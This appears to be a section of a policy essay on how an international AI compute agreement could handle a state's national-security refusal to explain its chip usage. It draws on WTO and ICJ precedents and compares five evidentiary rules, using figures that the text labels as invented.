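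Without checks in place beforehand, the state could not prove even a true account. It could offer inspectors its logs, electricity bills and repair records, and let them interview the engineers. This evidence might expose a careless lie, but it could not rule out 35 hours of training somewhere in the 90 days.

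## Who decides whether a secrecy claim is accepted

Inspection may not settle whether the defence claim is true, because the state may refuse to let inspectors see the 20,000 chips or may show them inconclusive logs. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the claim. No court has heard such a claim about computing, but international judges and trade panels have dealt with similar ones about warships, tariffs and wartime archives.

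### Exceptions that a state judges for itself

A self-judging clause is an exception where the state invoking it claims the right to decide whether its conditions are met. The best-known candidate is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. It allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether the member could also decide for itself that one of these conditions was met.

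The first panel to rule on the question heard a complaint by Ukraine. In 2016 Russia had made Ukrainian road and rail cargo for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus and banned some of it. Russia invoked Article XXI and said the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not judge the matter.

The WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected both arguments. It held that the existence of a war or an emergency is an objective fact that outsiders can establish. A state may decide what its essential security interests are and what it must do to protect them, but only in good faith. It must describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and its measures must at least plausibly protect them. The less an emergency resembles armed conflict, the more the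 state has to explain.

Russia passed this test while disclosing very little. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country that had lost control of its border, and said it used this form to avoid giving information it could not disclose. Its representative then pointed to a passage about Crimea and the fighting in the east in one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel found Russia's account "minimally satisfactory", largely because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the armed conflict. The state with 20,000 chips could not rely on public facts in this way, because outsiders do not know how much secret military computing is normal.

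The plausibility test is also easy to pass. Russia's 2016 restrictions passed, although Ukraine said they were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that they were an immediate response to the agreement, but thought this only partly explained them. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic study of the case, finds obvious commercial motives and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. A ministry that had secretly trained a forbidden model would probably pass too, because it could plausibly say that it used its AI chips to read intercepted messages.

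The United States lost when it made a similar claim about its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The US trade representative's filing, *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, describes Article XXI as a member's right to take the action it considers necessary in wartime or another emergency. The government maintained that only the member could judge this. But according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), it also argued late in the case that an emergency had existed. The supposed emergency was an oversupply of steel, according to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. The panel in China's case found no emergency within the meaning of Article XXI, so the exception did not justify the tariffs (WTO, 2022).

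The ruling had no practical effect. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely and meant the United States did not have to change its tariffs.

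American officials were more cautious when they drafted the exception. In 1947 their delegate warned that a clause covering any measure related to a state's security "would permit anything under the sun". He also thought that a member harmed by a permitted security measure could seek some redress. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging* describes a version in which affected members could claim only for lost trade benefits, without any finding of a violation. An AI agreement could borrow this idea. A state that refused to explain 90 days of computing might have to switch off 20,000 chips for the next 90 days, without anyone ruling that it had cheated. The state would lose computing time for its secrecy, but this would not undo a forbidden training run.

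The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, reviewed a self-judging clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked for the file of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead there in 1995. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court said France had very wide discretion but still had to use it in good faith. The judges checked whether a competent authority had made the decision for a reason the treaty allowed. They found that it had, partly because the file contained intelligence documents. But the treaty also required reasons for any refusal, and France breached that duty because its letter gave none. France could still keep the file.

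Copying Article XXI whole into an AI agreement would be a mistake, because its first paragraph lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Russia relied on that paragraph, while Ukraine said Russia could not use it to avoid proving its case. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has explicitly defined how the right to withhold information affects the review of a security claim. This uncertainty is tolerable in trade agreements because their main obligations concern goods. The main obligation in a compute declaration is to provide information, so the same paragraph could cancel that obligation. Drafters could instead split the decision as the 2019 ruling did. The state would judge whether it needs secret computing, and outsiders would check conditions such as the number of chips and advance notice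 of the site.

### When a state withholds evidence

A state may refuse to show its evidence even to outsiders who can review its secrecy claim. The reviewers must then decide whether to draw an adverse inference, that is, to treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence would be unfavourable. Under its Statute, the International Court of Justice can request documents and take formal note of any refusal, but the Statute has no rule on what the judges should conclude from one.

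In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain brought a case against Albania at the International Court of Justice. Albania argued that the British warships had come to intimidate it and observe its coastal defences. One commander's report on those defences mentioned orders called XCU. When the Court asked for the orders, Britain withheld them on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses refused to answer questions about them.

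The International Court of Justice (1949) said it could not draw from this refusal any conclusions different from those suggested by "the actual events". British witnesses said the guns had been in their normal peacetime position, and none of the ships had opened fire after the explosions. Britain also said the orders covered only how to respond to fire from the shore, and there had been none. The judges found, by 14 votes to two, that the October voyage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. The legal scholar Anthony Carty, who later studied the British archives, argued that the withheld orders would have weakened Britain's case.

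The Court was more willing to draw inferences against Albania. It had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines, but it reasoned that nobody could have laid them unnoticed while Albania was watching the channel so closely. It said that when one state controls the place where the evidence is, its victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", and that such evidence has special weight when linked facts lead to a single conclusion.

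This reasoning suits a data centre on a rival's military base, because the accuser cannot enter to collect proof. But either training or intelligence analysis would explain the electricity use, so the known facts about the 20,000 chips do not lead to a single conclusion. A tribunal that followed the Corfu judgment would probably want more evidence before finding that the state had trained a forbidden model.

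The Court was equally cautious when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Bosnia wanted unedited minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which had directed the Yugoslav army during the war. Serbia had given them to the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the public copies had passages blacked out. Memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* reproduces a press article in which lawyers say Serbia openly wanted the cuts to protect its position in the case. This evidence of Serbia's motive is second-hand, but it shows why a state's national security claim needs checking.

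In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice refused to order Serbia to produce the unedited minutes because Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the criminal tribunal. Bosnia's lawyer, Sakib Softic, gave the same explanation in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*. The judges said they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions, but they drew none. They held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed the genocide or been an accomplice.

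Al-Khasawneh (2007), the Court's vice-president, disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*. He argued that the minutes could have clarified Serbia's intent and its control over the killers, and that the Court should have demanded them. He thought that if Serbia refused, the Court should have either shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely. He pointed out that the Statute requires the Court to note a refusal, but the majority noted only Bosnia's suggestion. Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia appointed for the case, also criticised the decision not to demand the documents.

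The majority had some reason for caution. Serbia had not disobeyed any order to produce the minutes. The Court also requires fully conclusive proof of genocide, and the blacked-out passages might have had nothing to do with it. But the judges themselves had decided not to ask for the passages. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring the reviewing body to request the evidence and stating in advance what would follow from a refusal.

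### Showing the secret to a judge

A tribunal can sometimes examine a secret without making it public. In 1997, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted Croatian military records for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Croatia said it alone could decide which records to withhold for national security. The appeals judges rejected this claim because a state could then withhold the documents that would decide a case.

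The tribunal's judges described a procedure to protect real secrets. The state would show the documents to a single judge behind closed doors, with no lawyers for the other side and no transcript. The judge would return anything irrelevant without filing it, and the state could black out parts of the rest if a senior official explained why in a sworn statement. For a few exceptionally sensitive documents of little relevance, a minister could instead sign a statement confirming that he had read the document himself, summarising it and giving precise reasons for withholding it. If the judge was not satisfied, the tribunal could find that the state had failed to comply and report this to the UN Security Council.

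Under Article 72 of the International Criminal Court's 1998 statute, a state claiming secrecy and the Court must first try to find another source, a summary, an edited copy or a closed hearing that would meet the need. If they fail, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless the reasons would themselves reveal the secret. The judges cannot always order disclosure. If a state refuses a request for cooperation on national security grounds, they can hold further closed hearings, report the state for breaking its obligations, and infer that a fact does or does not exist.

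In a criminal trial, an inference drawn from a state's refusal to disclose evidence can affect a defendant who has no control over the state's secrets. It would be fairer under an AI agreement, where the state withholding the evidence would usually also be the one under suspicion. However, the United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, so they have not accepted Article 72 of its statute, which allows this inference.

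A procedure designed for paper files would need changes before reviewers could use it on a data centre. One server can process 57 million tokens in an hour. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 2,850 hours to read them, well over a year of full-time work. Reviewers would therefore have to rely mainly on technical records and read messages only in spot checks.

Reviewers would also need permission to pass on their conclusions. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges could see the Supreme Defence Council's minutes in full, but the International Court of Justice decided Bosnia's case without the full minutes. The parties to an AI agreement would have to agree in advance to accept the reviewers' conclusions as evidence while the underlying records stayed secret.

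### Five rules for the 20,000 chips

The simplest rule would accept the claim if a senior official signed it. The defence minister could then state that the cluster ran a finished model for intelligence analysts without revealing any secrets, but could sign the same statement if engineers had used the cluster to train a forbidden model. At the assumed speed, the 90 days were long enough for about 62 training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

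An American case shows that an official's signature on a secrecy claim may prove little. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The secretary of the Air Force signed a claim that releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. One engineer's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A court later refused to reopen the case, saying that even ordinary facts about the aircraft might have been sensitive in the 1950s.

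Another rule would accept the claim only for a fixed time, such as two years, after which the state would have to open the records it had sealed during the 90 days. An honest state could often accept this because many intercepted messages lose their value quickly, but two years might be far too short to protect the method of interception. Britain kept its wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park largely secret until 1974, almost three decades after the war. A dishonest state could use its forbidden model for two years before anyone saw the records.

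The agreement could instead allow each state a fixed number of secrecy claims. An honest agency that works around the clock would soon use them up, while a cheating state would need only one to hide a training run. The rule would prevent this only if the claims covered little computing. For this cluster, the claims would have to total less than 35 hours, because a state could split one training run across several shorter claims.

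Under closed review, cleared experts would examine the records and report only whether they had found a forbidden run. Each side could strike names from an agreed list, but the host should not be able to reject every expert by refusing security clearances. If the operator had locked the records against later changes during the 90 days, reviewers would have a good chance of telling an honest account from a false one. Otherwise, a dishonest state could write convincing logs afterwards, and an honest state's logs might have suspicious-looking gaps.

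The strictest rule would treat the unexplained compute as prohibited training unless the state offered other proof. An honest state could provide that proof only if slow, sealed connections had been in place beforehand. A dishonest state would be caught with or without those connections, unless it had found a way around the checks.

To compare the errors, suppose states make 100 such claims, of which 90 are honest and 10 hide a forbidden run. All the figures in the table are invented.

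| Rule | Honest states found guilty of forbidden training | Forbidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Official's signature | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Acceptance for two years | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 until the records open |
| Closed review of unsealed records | 5 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Violation unless proved otherwise, no earlier checks | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Violation unless proved otherwise, slow links already installed | 5 of 90 | 1 of 10 |

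Without earlier checks, missing a forbidden run must be more than nine times as bad as condemning an honest state for the strict rule to do better than the signature. Closed review does better than both if missing a run is between one and 17 times as bad. Someone who thinks a single run could lead to human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, would put the ratio far above 17 and choose the strict rule, but someone who expects a model slightly over the cap to be harmless would not.

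The rules would also change how states behave. Accepting signatures would encourage cheating, so more than ten of the next 100 claims might be false. The strict rule would give honest states a reason to install slow links or seal their records before starting secret work, so far fewer of them would be wrongly condemned. It would be reasonable to introduce the strict rule only after states have had time to put these checks in place.

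### Separating silence from guilt

Much of the harm from a strict rule comes from treating a refusal to explain as proof of forbidden training. The agreement could avoid this by making a finding that a state failed to account for its computing separate from a finding that it trained a prohibited model.

The first finding would not depend on what the chips had been used for. If the agreement required an explanation or an acceptable substitute within, say, 60 days, a state that provided neither by then would be in breach. That would include an honest state protecting a real source, but nobody would have falsely accused it of anything. *Djibouti v. France* is a useful precedent because the Court found that France had failed to give reasons, but did not find that it had wrongly withheld the file.

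The penalties should fit the lesser breach. The state might have to switch off the cluster, connect it through slow links or give up its allowance for secret computing for a few years. These measures would reduce the danger even if nobody learned what had happened. They would also deter a state from repeatedly accepting a small penalty in return for a secret training run, especially if the penalty grew each time.

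A finding of prohibited training, like the draft agreement's presumption about a state's aims, would need positive evidence, such as network traffic typical of training, a copy of the model or testimony from an engineer. A state's refusal of closed review could still count as part of the evidence. Suppose one secrecy claim in ten is false, and that 90% of the states making false claims refuse closed review but only 30% of honest states do. A refusal then raises the chance that the state cheated from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to investigate further, but three-quarters of the states that refused would be innocent.

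Suppose the network counters also show a pattern that appears in 80% of forbidden runs but only 5% of intelligence work. If the two signs are independent, the chance of a forbidden run rises to about 84%. That might justify sanctions, but it would be a weak basis for a military strike, because about one in six states showing both signs would be innocent.

The agreement's technical staff could establish from the register, the meters and the calendar that a state had missed its deadline, but a finding of prohibited training would need judges or a vote of the parties. The draft agreement's consensus rule would let the United States or China block either finding against itself. The WTO has a better rule for its panel reports, which take effect unless every member agrees to reject them or a party appeals. Given the steel cases, an AI agreement should also require the chips to stay off during any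 appeal.
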